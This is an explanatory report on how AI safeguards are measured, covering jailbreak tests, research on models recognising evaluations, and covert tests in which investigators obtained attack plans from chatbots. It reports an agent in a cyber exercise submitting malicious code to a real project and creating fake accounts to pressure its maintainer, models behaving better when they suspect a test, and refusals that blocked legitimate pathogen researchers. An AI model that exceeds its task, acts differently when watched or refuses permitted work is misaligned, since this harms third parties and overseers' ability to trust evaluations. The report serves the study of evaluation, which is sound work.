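By July 2026, FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks had produced no universal bypass of either company's current flagship or of the preceding models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's contractor likewise found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. These tests used different methods, attackers and definitions of success, so their results can't be combined into a single trend. But they point in the same direction, and some of the testers had been sceptical. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast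 interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, as "until recently fairly bearish" about building effective defences.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Other developers' newer models have not always improved in the same way. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten universal jailbreaks that the expert had found for biology in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

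Stronger protection also hinders honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block more probably harmless requests than its earlier models' filters did, accepting more false alarms to get fewer dangerous answers. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak.

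### Comparing the measures

Each way of reporting safeguard strength answers a different question.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | How often the model declines a fixed list of requests | How easily a different approach succeeds |
| Break rate per attempt | How often a given set of attackers or attacks succeeds | Differences in skill, and failures that come from a few techniques |
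| Cost or expert time to a universal jailbreak | How much work a reliable bypass takes with a given method | Cheaper methods that the testers did not try, and whether the help is any good |
| Severity rating | How dangerous a particular jailbreak is | Jailbreaks that nobody has found or reported |

Cost and expert time come closest to measuring misuse resistance, because they describe what an attacker has to supply. They are also the hardest to measure consistently, because the hours needed depend on the tester's skill and the dollar cost depends on the toolkit. A report of "seven hours" is useful only if it includes who was testing and what counted as success.

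Severity ratings for jailbreaks are newer. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers. The Forum would grade jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Ferreira likens the proposal to CVSS, the system security teams use to score software flaws.

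Anthropic's earlier draft, which covers only cybersecurity, is one such scale. Assessors score a jailbreak on the company's four axes and add the scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the last. They can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools scores 0 overall, however easily it works.

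The level can therefore change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

FAR.AI's results would provide only part of such a rating. Its jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 are broad by definition, since each works on at least three-quarters of a domain's requests, and most of their components are public. But FAR.AI did not measure how much the answers would add to what an attacker could already do, and under Anthropic's draft, that score determines whether a jailbreak counts at all.

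## Do models and developers do better on tests they can recognise?

Models often refuse more when they can tell they are being tested, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one experiment, telling four open-weight models that they were in a safety evaluation raised their refusals of harmful requests by about 14 percentage points on average. Other experiments found little change, and at least one model refused less. The evidence that developers tune their models to known tests is weaker and mostly indirect, because outsiders can rarely see the training data.

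### Three ways to inflate a score

A refusal score can be too high because the test items were in the training data or because the developer trained the model on requests in the same style, even if the model doesn't recognise the test. It can also be too high because the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

AdvBench has been public since 2023, so its requests are presumably in the training data of most current models. Having a harmful request in the training data does not by itself teach a model to refuse it. The score rises if the developer's post-training pairs that request with a refusal, or if the training data includes papers that list the request as a test item and the model learns to treat it as one. A tester could check by writing new requests of the same style and difficulty. If the model refuses a smaller share of the new requests, it has probably learned the old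 ones.

That check would miss a model tuned to the style of the test, because the model would refuse the new requests too. Developers can tune a model this way without meaning to cheat, since staff who write training examples may base their idea of a harmful request on the public benchmarks. To detect this tuning, a tester has to change the style, as Golchin and Wetter did when they removed the alarming words. The models then gave much more harmful help. Tuning would produce that result, but it would also occur if the models had memorised the original requests or failed to detect the harm in the new wording.

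Results from the Kimi models hint at something similar. In FAR.AI's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct request but complied when testers used one simple bypass, as would be expected of a model tuned to refuse direct requests. LatchBio's company blog post *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a biosecurity refusal test in which the earlier Kimi K3 speculated in its reasoning about what "the grader would check", even when the prompt didn't mention a grader. This suggests that K3 picked up the habit in training, but a few transcripts chosen by a company are weak evidence of how it did so.

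OLMo 3, an open model with several published checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), provides better evidence about training. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) counted how often each checkpoint mentioned being tested while it reasoned about harmful requests. The rate was similar after the first two stages of post-training and substantially higher after the last, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. A model trained this way is graded for much of its training, so it may learn to look for signs of grading in other settings. If so, developers could be making their models more alert to tests without training them on any safety benchmark.

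### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

One way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues used this method in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) and found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance. The models could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety, according to Zhuang and Aranguri's *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026).

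Asking a model may give it the idea that it is being tested. Researchers can instead read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, usually by having a second model search it for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." The two methods can give very different results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 2% of runs, but identified such a test 45% of the time when the testers asked it afterwards what the task was for. A single percentage, such as the 60% for Kimi K2.6 in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, is therefore hard to compare with a figure from another study.

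A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still used the special style 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often. The experiment shows that models can behave differently in tests without mentioning testing in their reasoning. Because the researchers trained the models to do this, it does not show how often such behaviour arises in ordinary models.

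Researchers look for unspoken awareness with probes, simple formulas that sort a model's internal activations into "test" and "real use". Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and found that the signal grew predictably with model size. Probes make mistakes, though. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues built one that had an AUC of 0.81 on texts it had not seen, where 1 is perfect. It may also have learned something that merely accompanies tests, such as stilted wording.

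None of these methods shows whether awareness changes what the model does. To find out, researchers keep the request the same and vary how much the situation looks like a test.

### Whether suspicion changes refusals

Two early studies suggest that recognising a test may make a model's safety results better or worse. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) defined its title term as a model recognising a test and changing its behaviour in a way that affects the result. Giving a model a basic memory made it 2.55 times as likely to recognise the test, and its safety score was 28.2% higher. Memory could have affected the score in other ways, so recognition may not account for all of the increase. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) noted that a model that thinks it is being tested may instead comply more readily, because nothing real seems to be at stake.

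The most direct evidence about refusals comes from Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*. They gave four open-weight models 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones in English and five Indian languages. They placed one of five short notes before each request. The plainest said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the other four also mentioned monitoring or testing. A judge model that could not see the notes labelled each answer. The table shows how much refusals rose, in percentage points, compared with the plain note.

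| What the note added | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, scored by a red team | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| The same information, written as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| A safety team logs and reviews the responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| The company logs responses to improve the product | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit note raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, and 23 of the increases were statistically significant. The average increase was 10.6 points in English and 14.4 in the Indian languages. In the Indian languages, the note also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3%, so part of the apparent improvement was over-refusal.

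Real benchmarks are seldom labelled as tests, so 13.8 points is probably too high an estimate for cases where a model can only infer that it is being tested. Comparing the two notes about logging may be more relevant. Both tell the model that its answers are kept, but only one mentions a safety team, and that one produced 4.6 points more refusals. If a model's benchmark score of 95% were too high by that amount, its true failure rate would be 9.6%, almost double the published 5%. But mentioning a safety team may also remind the model of the rules, so some of the 4.6 points may not come from recognising a test. The four models were also fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so the figure may not apply to the leading products.

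The purpose a model attributes to a test also seems to matter. Zhuang and Aranguri selected the 55 harmful prompts from FORTRESS, a public safety test, that most often led Qwen3-32B to mention being tested. They collected 500 answers to each and sorted them by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| Suspicion in the reasoning | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% |
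| The user is testing my ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| The user is testing my limits | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of some unstated kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The overall refusal rate was 44.7%, ten points above the rate for answers with no suspicion of a test. If suspicion caused the whole difference, it added ten points to the score on these prompts. That is close to an upper limit for this model, because the researchers chose prompts that made it suspicious and because the danger of the requests could explain part of the gap. A model that notices the danger may be more likely both to refuse and to suspect a test.

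Feng, Minegishi and colleagues tested that explanation in another model, QwQ-32B. They identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when the model wrote about being tested, and fixed 5,000 of them at their ordinary levels. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused less, even in answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway. The researchers estimate that the loss of these remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct effect on refusal. When the researchers left that effect in place, refusals partly recovered while remarks about tests stayed rare. In this model, at least, suspicion of being tested and refusal depend on some of the same neurons, so they would rise and fall together even if neither caused the other.

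Other studies found mixed effects or almost none. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and found limited effects on behaviour. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B. Zhuang and Aranguri had studied the same model, so Zhuang and Aranguri's figures may describe an unusually sensitive model. In a draft report, Jonnalagadda (2026) put the information about testing in the prompt instead. This raised refusals in one model, lowered them in another and had no clear effect in four.

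These findings are easier to reconcile if a remark about testing mostly results from how the model has already read the request. Editing the remark would then change little, while a note placed before the request could still affect that reading. This would explain why Garg and colleagues found a larger effect than Knecht and colleagues, but not why Jonnalagadda's models reacted so differently from one another. For now, it is reasonable to treat a refusal score from an obvious test as possibly several points too high, but not to assume the same correction for every model.

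### The UK institute's investigation of Mythos 5

The most serious recent case involved an AI agent's own actions rather than a model's response to a harmful request. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

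In that run, Mythos 5 behaved badly, targeting real people whom it had described as part of the simulation. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will notice a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore checked whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5.

The researchers replayed the incident with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the internet. When a task grows too long for a model to keep in view, the software condenses the earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers added as many as 16 indications to this summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it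 resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, the model argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. The model's belief that this was only a test may therefore have been more of an excuse than a cause. The researchers caution that they had little information about the model's training and that a model's written reasons may be inaccurate.

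AISI's researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Claude models look far safer, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change.

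GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its output stated that its tools were returning made-up results. It may have attacked more freely because it treated the scenario as harmless, so its attack rate might be lower in real use. A model could therefore look worse than it is if it suspects a simulation, or better if it suspects a test of its conduct. Testers who record only whether the model was "aware" would miss this difference.

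In the replay, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Their answers to direct questions about harm were a poor guide to what they did in the middle of a long task, which is relevant to tests that put questions to a model.

### Making tests harder to recognise

Private test items such as Gray Swan's stay out of the training data, but a model can still recognise them as tests. If they share the style of the public items, testers also cannot use them to detect tuning to those items. Outsiders cannot check whether private items are realistic or correctly graded. A tester who sends them through a developer's own service also shows them to the developer, which is a reason to hide the testing from the developer too.

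Tests based on real use address style and recognition more directly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated work with a coding agent to records of UK AISI staff using a real coding tool. Models did little better than chance at telling the two apart. This shows that convincing tests are possible, at least for ordinary coding work, where an organisation can collect plenty of its own examples.

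Real harmful requests are much harder to collect. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a serious one, a random sample of a million conversations would include about 100. A model that refused 99% of them would fail about once, which is too few failures to estimate its failure rate reliably. Testers could use a filter to find more, but it would mainly find requests that look harmful and miss many of the carefully worded ones. Conversations recorded with an older model can also mislead, because the person might have replied differently to the new model's answers.

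Another approach is to put the same request in two settings, one that resembles a benchmark and one that resembles ordinary use. Suppose a tester has 400 such pairs. The model refuses only the benchmark version in 30 pairs, only the realistic version in six, and treats both versions alike in the rest. Its refusal rate is then six percentage points higher on the benchmark versions (24 of 400), and a 30-to-6 split would be very unlikely by chance. Garg and colleagues used this kind of comparison for each model and language.

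It is hard to change only how test-like a request looks. A realistic setting may also supply an innocent reason for asking, so a drop in refusals could reflect good judgment about a less suspicious request. Realistic detail may also fail to disguise the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in tests of agents, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. If the same is true of refusal tests, a blunt request for bomb instructions will look like a test item however natural the surrounding conversation is.

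Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness of being tested from inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, discusses Anthropic's attempt to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more. This suggests that awareness had been holding the misbehaviour back, but the QwQ-32B experiment shows that the same intervention can weaken refusal directly. The altered model may therefore behave worse than the original would in real use.

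## What did covert tests of AI chatbots find?

In spring 2026, US government investigators posing as ordinary users got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, even though safeguards had triggered on all four. A few months earlier, campaigners and journalists posing as 13-year-old boys got help with planning violence from eight of ten chatbots. Both tests were too small to show how often such attempts succeed. But the government test recorded whether the person ended up with what they wanted, which a refusal benchmark leaves out.

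### How GAO tested the chatbots

GAO released its report on AI chatbots, GAO-27-108814, on 18 November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked how people could use commercial AI tools to harm national security and the economy. After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: building an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and attacking the electrical grid. They picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026, randomly assigned two to each scenario, and tested each platform once. The developers did not know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

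*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. The investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They began on free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. Each test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The time limit gave platforms some chance of passing, because testers without one could continue until something worked.

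The investigators then checked the answers in the real world. They consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials and visited suggested locations. They did not build anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. GAO called information viable if someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. This is a much better check than most benchmarks have, since an automated grader usually judges only whether an answer sounds specific and convincing. It still does not show that an attack would succeed, which would also depend on factors such as the weather and the police.

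### What the investigators got

Each platform declined requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past these safeguards each time with what GAO calls common techniques, and every platform produced viable information in less than 12 hours. All four suggested specific targets, and three suggested when to attack. GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which platform produced which plan. Given the stopping rule, the 12 hours are probably hours of work, which could have been spread over several days.

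The plans contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one put roads in the wrong place and another left out high walls around its targets. Brinsa mentions a third, set at a venue on a date when it had no event. An attacker could find errors like these by visiting the site, as the investigators did, but a careless one might miss them.

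The early part of the test resembled a small refusal benchmark. According to Brinsa, the investigators started with prewritten prompts from the US standards agency NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, none of which worked on any of the four platforms. The investigators then wrote each new message in response to the last answer, and this worked on all four. A tester who had stopped after the prewritten prompts would have passed every platform. The later messages differed in wording as well as in number, so the test does not show whether they worked because of persistence or better wording.

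GAO's result is compatible with FAR.AI's tests that July, which covered explosives among other subjects and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GAO ran its tests in the spring, probably on earlier models, and its investigators could adapt to each answer, whereas FAR.AI used fixed jailbreaks. The investigators also needed only one plan from each platform, and a patient user can still get one from a product with no universal jailbreak.

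### Counting responses and counting conversations

OpenAI's reply to GAO shows how much a result depends on what the tester counts. According to Brinsa, the company wrote that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy expectations. By that count, 99.1% of the responses were acceptable, yet ChatGPT was one of the four platforms that gave GAO a viable plan.

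One possible explanation is that the three bad responses contained the critical information. A user can ignore the 322 acceptable responses and use those three. If each response has an independent 0.9% chance of failing, a conversation with 325 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

The plan may also have come mostly from responses that were acceptable on their own. Someone planning a burglary could ask when a street festival will empty a neighbourhood, how long the police usually take to arrive and which locks are common in older houses. A tourist, a journalist and a locksmith might ask the same questions, so a grader who saw only one answer would have no reason to mark it as harmful. The earlier biology experiment with GPT-5 showed that this approach can work.

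OpenAI and GAO may also disagree about what is harmful. GAO says that the information was not new, and a company's policy might allow a model to repeat published facts that an investigator would consider dangerous as part of a plan. These explanations call for different remedies, and the pass rate alone does not show which one ChatGPT needs. OpenAI would need better refusals if the harm came from the three responses, better monitoring of whole conversations if it came from the harmless-looking ones, and a stricter policy if OpenAI disagrees with GAO about the content.

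A pass rate per response also rises when an attacker keeps trying without success. Suppose a tester gets three harmful responses from the first 50 messages, for a pass rate of 94%. If the model refuses the next 275 messages, the pass rate rises to 99.1%, even though the tester still has the three harmful responses.

FedScoop reported another such count from GAO's discussions with one company. The company's representatives said that of more than 300 prompts from the test, about a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third led the model to redirect the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who spoke about the work, did not name the company. It may have been OpenAI, since 325 is a little over 300. Walsh responded that, whatever the proportions, the investigators "got the nefarious information that we were after".

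A grader can avoid the problem by reading the whole conversation and deciding whether the person got usable harmful help. In the following invented example, a tester has ten conversations with each of two models, and every conversation contains 30 responses.

| | Harmful responses | Where they occur | Acceptable responses | Conversations without harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 of 300 | One in each conversation | 96.7% | 0 of 10 |
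| Model B | 10 of 300 | All in one conversation | 96.7% | 9 of 10 |

The two models have the same score per response, but everyone who tried to misuse Model A succeeded, compared with one person in ten for Model B. If harmless-looking answers can add up to a plan, a person can also succeed without receiving a single harmful response, which would further widen the gap between the score per response and the share of people who succeed.

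Scoring by conversation is harder to do well. The result depends on how long testers may continue, so a score means little without a limit such as GAO's 24 hours. Graders must also decide whether scattered facts amount to useful help, when they already disagree about single answers that help indirectly. Someone can also spread the questions over several conversations or accounts, which makes even a whole conversation too small a unit to score. OpenAI's measure for repeated attempts, which gives a model credit only if it avoids unsafe help every time, partly addresses these problems. It would probably have counted the ChatGPT test as a failure, but would still miss a plan built entirely from acceptable answers.

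### Suspensions that came too late

One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and Brinsa reports that GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. In all three cases, the investigators already had the information.

A late suspension may still have some value, because carrying out an attack takes time and a company that notices a suspicious conversation the next day might be able to alert the police before anything happens. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) links to its coverage of an OpenAI post from 30 October, in which OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. GAO's test ended when the platform produced the information, so it could not measure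 how well this kind of protection works, and neither can a refusal benchmark.

Suspending an account does little if the company never connects it to a real person or if the user opens another. And if the early, blunt prompts triggered the suspension, the reviewers might never have noticed a user who began with the careful ones.

### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test and pointed to their existing policies and safeguards. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings "as well as the work that remains", according to Mascaro.

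Anthropic's reply was the most critical of the test. The company accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings, and according to FedScoop it disputed the comparison between the models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. This may not have been enough for Anthropic to check them, depending on how much of the conversations GAO included. GAO published neither the prompts nor the full answers, which is a reasonable precaution with attack plans, but it means that outside readers have to rely on GAO's judgement of what was viable.

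SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that GAO's results came from paid accounts in the United States, for which it has "unique moderation policies". Brinsa, citing FedScoop, says the company considers these accounts lower risk than free or foreign ones. This may be true of the average customer, but anyone in the country with a payment card can get such an account. If the company applies looser safeguards to these accounts, an attacker could get easier access by buying a subscription, and a benchmark run on another kind of account would not reveal this.

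Anthropic also told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it expects that attackers can beat any single one. Brinsa objects that layers help only if they check for different things. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both. But if both filters rely mainly on the user's stated purpose, a lie that gets past one will usually get past the other, and together they will still miss close to 10%.

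This objection applies to any safeguard that depends on judging intent. OpenAI says its models should refuse "when the available context indicates illicit intent", but the user supplies most of that context. Evidence outside the user's control, such as the account's earlier conversations, would be harder to fake. A safeguard that judged the requested information itself, regardless of who was asking, would also be harder to deceive, but it would block a larger number of honest users.

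### Whether the safeguards "failed"

Journalists and GAO itself described the result in different ways. GAO's written report describes safeguards that triggered before investigators got around them. Walsh said more bluntly that they "didn't work". The summary above Dille's *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026) likewise describes the guardrails as failing to prevent investigators from developing detailed plans. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-run comparison of 11 outlets, found that accounts differed over which half of the story to put first.

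Both descriptions are accurate, but Walsh's is more useful to someone worried about misuse. If a chatbot refuses a request but later provides the information, the refusal hasn't kept that information from the user, much as an airport alarm can detect a bomb without stopping the passenger who carries it through.

But "didn't work" is too strong if it means the safeguards made no difference. After their prepared prompts failed, the investigators had to improvise, which took time and skill, and some people would have given up. How much of the delay came from the safeguards is unclear, because putting together a detailed plan takes time even with a model that never refuses. GAO could have found out by giving the same task to investigators using a model without safeguards.

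### The limits of GAO's test

Four successes in four tries show that each platform could produce such a plan, but not how often other people would succeed in getting one. GAO acknowledges that its sample was not statistically significant and that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook". The personas made the accounts look like those of novices, but the people typing were professional investigators who knew about common bypass techniques. Someone with less skill or patience might take much longer or get nothing.

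Even a reader who knows which platform was which cannot rank them from these results. Each platform was tested only once, on one scenario, so a difference between two of them might come from the task, luck, or the investigator's choice of words instead of the safeguards.

The test also doesn't show how much uplift the chatbots provided. GAO says that the information was not new but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is plausible, since chatbots are good at gathering and organising scattered information. But GAO had no comparison group using only a search engine, so although it measured how long the task took with a chatbot, it could not tell how much time the chatbot saved. If a capable person could have made a similar plan in two days of searching, the safeguards would matter less than the headlines implied.

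Finally, the products have changed. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI announced new limits on 30 October on what ChatGPT says about violence and weapons, due to begin in the following weeks. The companies have otherwise offered general assurances. Nobody outside the companies can tell from GAO's report whether such changes would have stopped the investigators. GAO could find out by repeating its tests, which would be more useful than the old result or the companies' assurances. Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, and Mascaro reports that one of her first hearings will be about AI risks.

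### Tests by campaigners and newsrooms

Campaign groups and journalists also test chatbots by posing as ordinary users. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, published the results of one of the largest of these tests, which it ran with CNN. GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They tested ten products in November and December 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. According to *8 of 10 AI Chatbots Helped Test Users Plan School Shootings*, the topics included school shootings, synagogue bombings and political assassinations.

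*Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that testers used 18 scenarios and that eight of the ten chatbots helped plan violent attacks. Claude and My AI refused most of the time, but only Claude "reliably discouraged" the supposed attackers.

The count of eight depends on what the testers counted as failure. A chatbot that usually refuses presumably helps sometimes, so all ten might have failed under GAO's standard, by which one helpful response is enough to fail. Fewer would have failed under a stricter definition of help. The figure is therefore hard to compare with GAO's four out of four, although both tests used ordinary accounts and dealt with violent attacks.

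A chatbot that takes age into account has extra reason to be careful with the CCDH test's 13-year-old persona, so helping that persona is a worse failure than giving an adult the same answer. But a child who asks for help behaves quite differently from a determined adult who hides the purpose and works around refusals for hours. The CCDH test is therefore more relevant to impulsive or vulnerable users, and the GAO test to patient ones.

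Some of the companies' objections to GAO's test would apply here too. CCDH tested even older models, and a developer could reasonably ask to see the full conversations before accepting CCDH's grading. CCDH also campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, so alarming results help its cause. That is a reason to look closely at how it chose its scenarios and graded the answers, just as developers' commercial interests are a reason to look closely at their benchmarks, but it doesn't change what the chatbots told the testers.

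Newsrooms also run smaller tests, sometimes on harms that the major benchmarks leave out. Bot Mutiny summarises one that the Guardian reported in October 2026, in which a tester asked chatbots to edit an AI-generated image of a woman wearing a hijab. ChatGPT and Grok removed the hijab on request. Gemini did so after the tester asked it to make her look more "western", and Claude said it would not make such an edit. A fixed test with only one of the two requests could have given a different result for Gemini.

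Claude did best in the CCDH test and refused to help in the Guardian's, but GAO obtained a viable plan from it and three other products. These results are compatible, because the models may have changed between the tests and GAO's investigators kept going after their first prompts failed. A buyer who had seen only the CCDH result could reasonably have concluded that Claude was the safest of the ten for a teenager, but not that it would stop an adult willing to keep trying for several hours.

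## Does a failure to refuse lead to real harm?

Most failures to refuse probably harm nobody. The answer may be wrong, a web search might have given the same information, or the person may never act on it. But criminals have used chatbots to steal data from thousands of organisations. Newer models also lose much less of their ability when jailbroken than older ones did. In trials with people, AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but it did not significantly raise the share who completed a series of laboratory tasks.

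### From a jailbreak to an attack

A simple formula separates the steps between a failed safeguard and actual harm:

expected extra attacks = N × p × u × s

The expected harm from misuse is N × p × u × s, multiplied by the average damage per attack. N is the number of people who try to misuse the AI product. Jailbreak tests measure only p, the chance that each of these people gets the help they ask for. The uplift, u, is how much that help raises a person's chance of having a workable plan, compared with the other means available to them, and s is the chance that a workable plan succeeds.

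In this invented example, Product A readily complies with harmful requests, but almost everything it provides is already on the web. Product B rarely complies, but when it does, its help is hard to find elsewhere.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| People who try (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting help (p) | 80% | 5% |
| Uplift (u) | 1 percentage point | 40 percentage points |
| Chance that a workable plan succeeds (s) | 10% | 10% |
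| Expected extra attacks | 0.8 | 2 |

Product B leads to two and a half times as many extra attacks as Product A, even though Product A fails 16 times as often. The harm also depends on the kind of attack, since one successful biological attack could do more damage than thousands of successful scams. Even a very small number in the last row can therefore be a serious concern.

Multiplying averages can also mislead, because the people who get past safeguards may be the ones most able to carry out a plan. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people are skilled and have a 50% chance of getting help and a 50% chance of making a workable plan succeed, while everyone else has a 1% chance of each. With an uplift of 10 points for everyone, the expected number of extra attacks is about 2.5. Putting the group's average chances into the formula gives only 0.35. Skilled people may gain less from the help, though,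 because they already know more, which would lower the expected number.

Nobody has good estimates for most of these factors, but forecasters don't expect harm to rise in proportion to uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future laboratory study found a fivefold uplift.

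### How good the answers are after a jailbreak

One reason to think that jailbreak results overstate the danger is that a jailbreak can damage the answer, as Souly and colleagues found with the attacks that best suppressed refusals. It is hard to measure this loss on real weapons questions, since few people can mark the answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as school maths problems. They then tried eight jailbreaks and calculated

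jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

where the accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model agreed to answer. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right and gets 45% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The worst jailbreak cut accuracy in maths by 92%, while others cost almost nothing. Some of these jailbreaks were about equally good at preventing refusals, so the attack success rate would not have shown which ones left the model useful.

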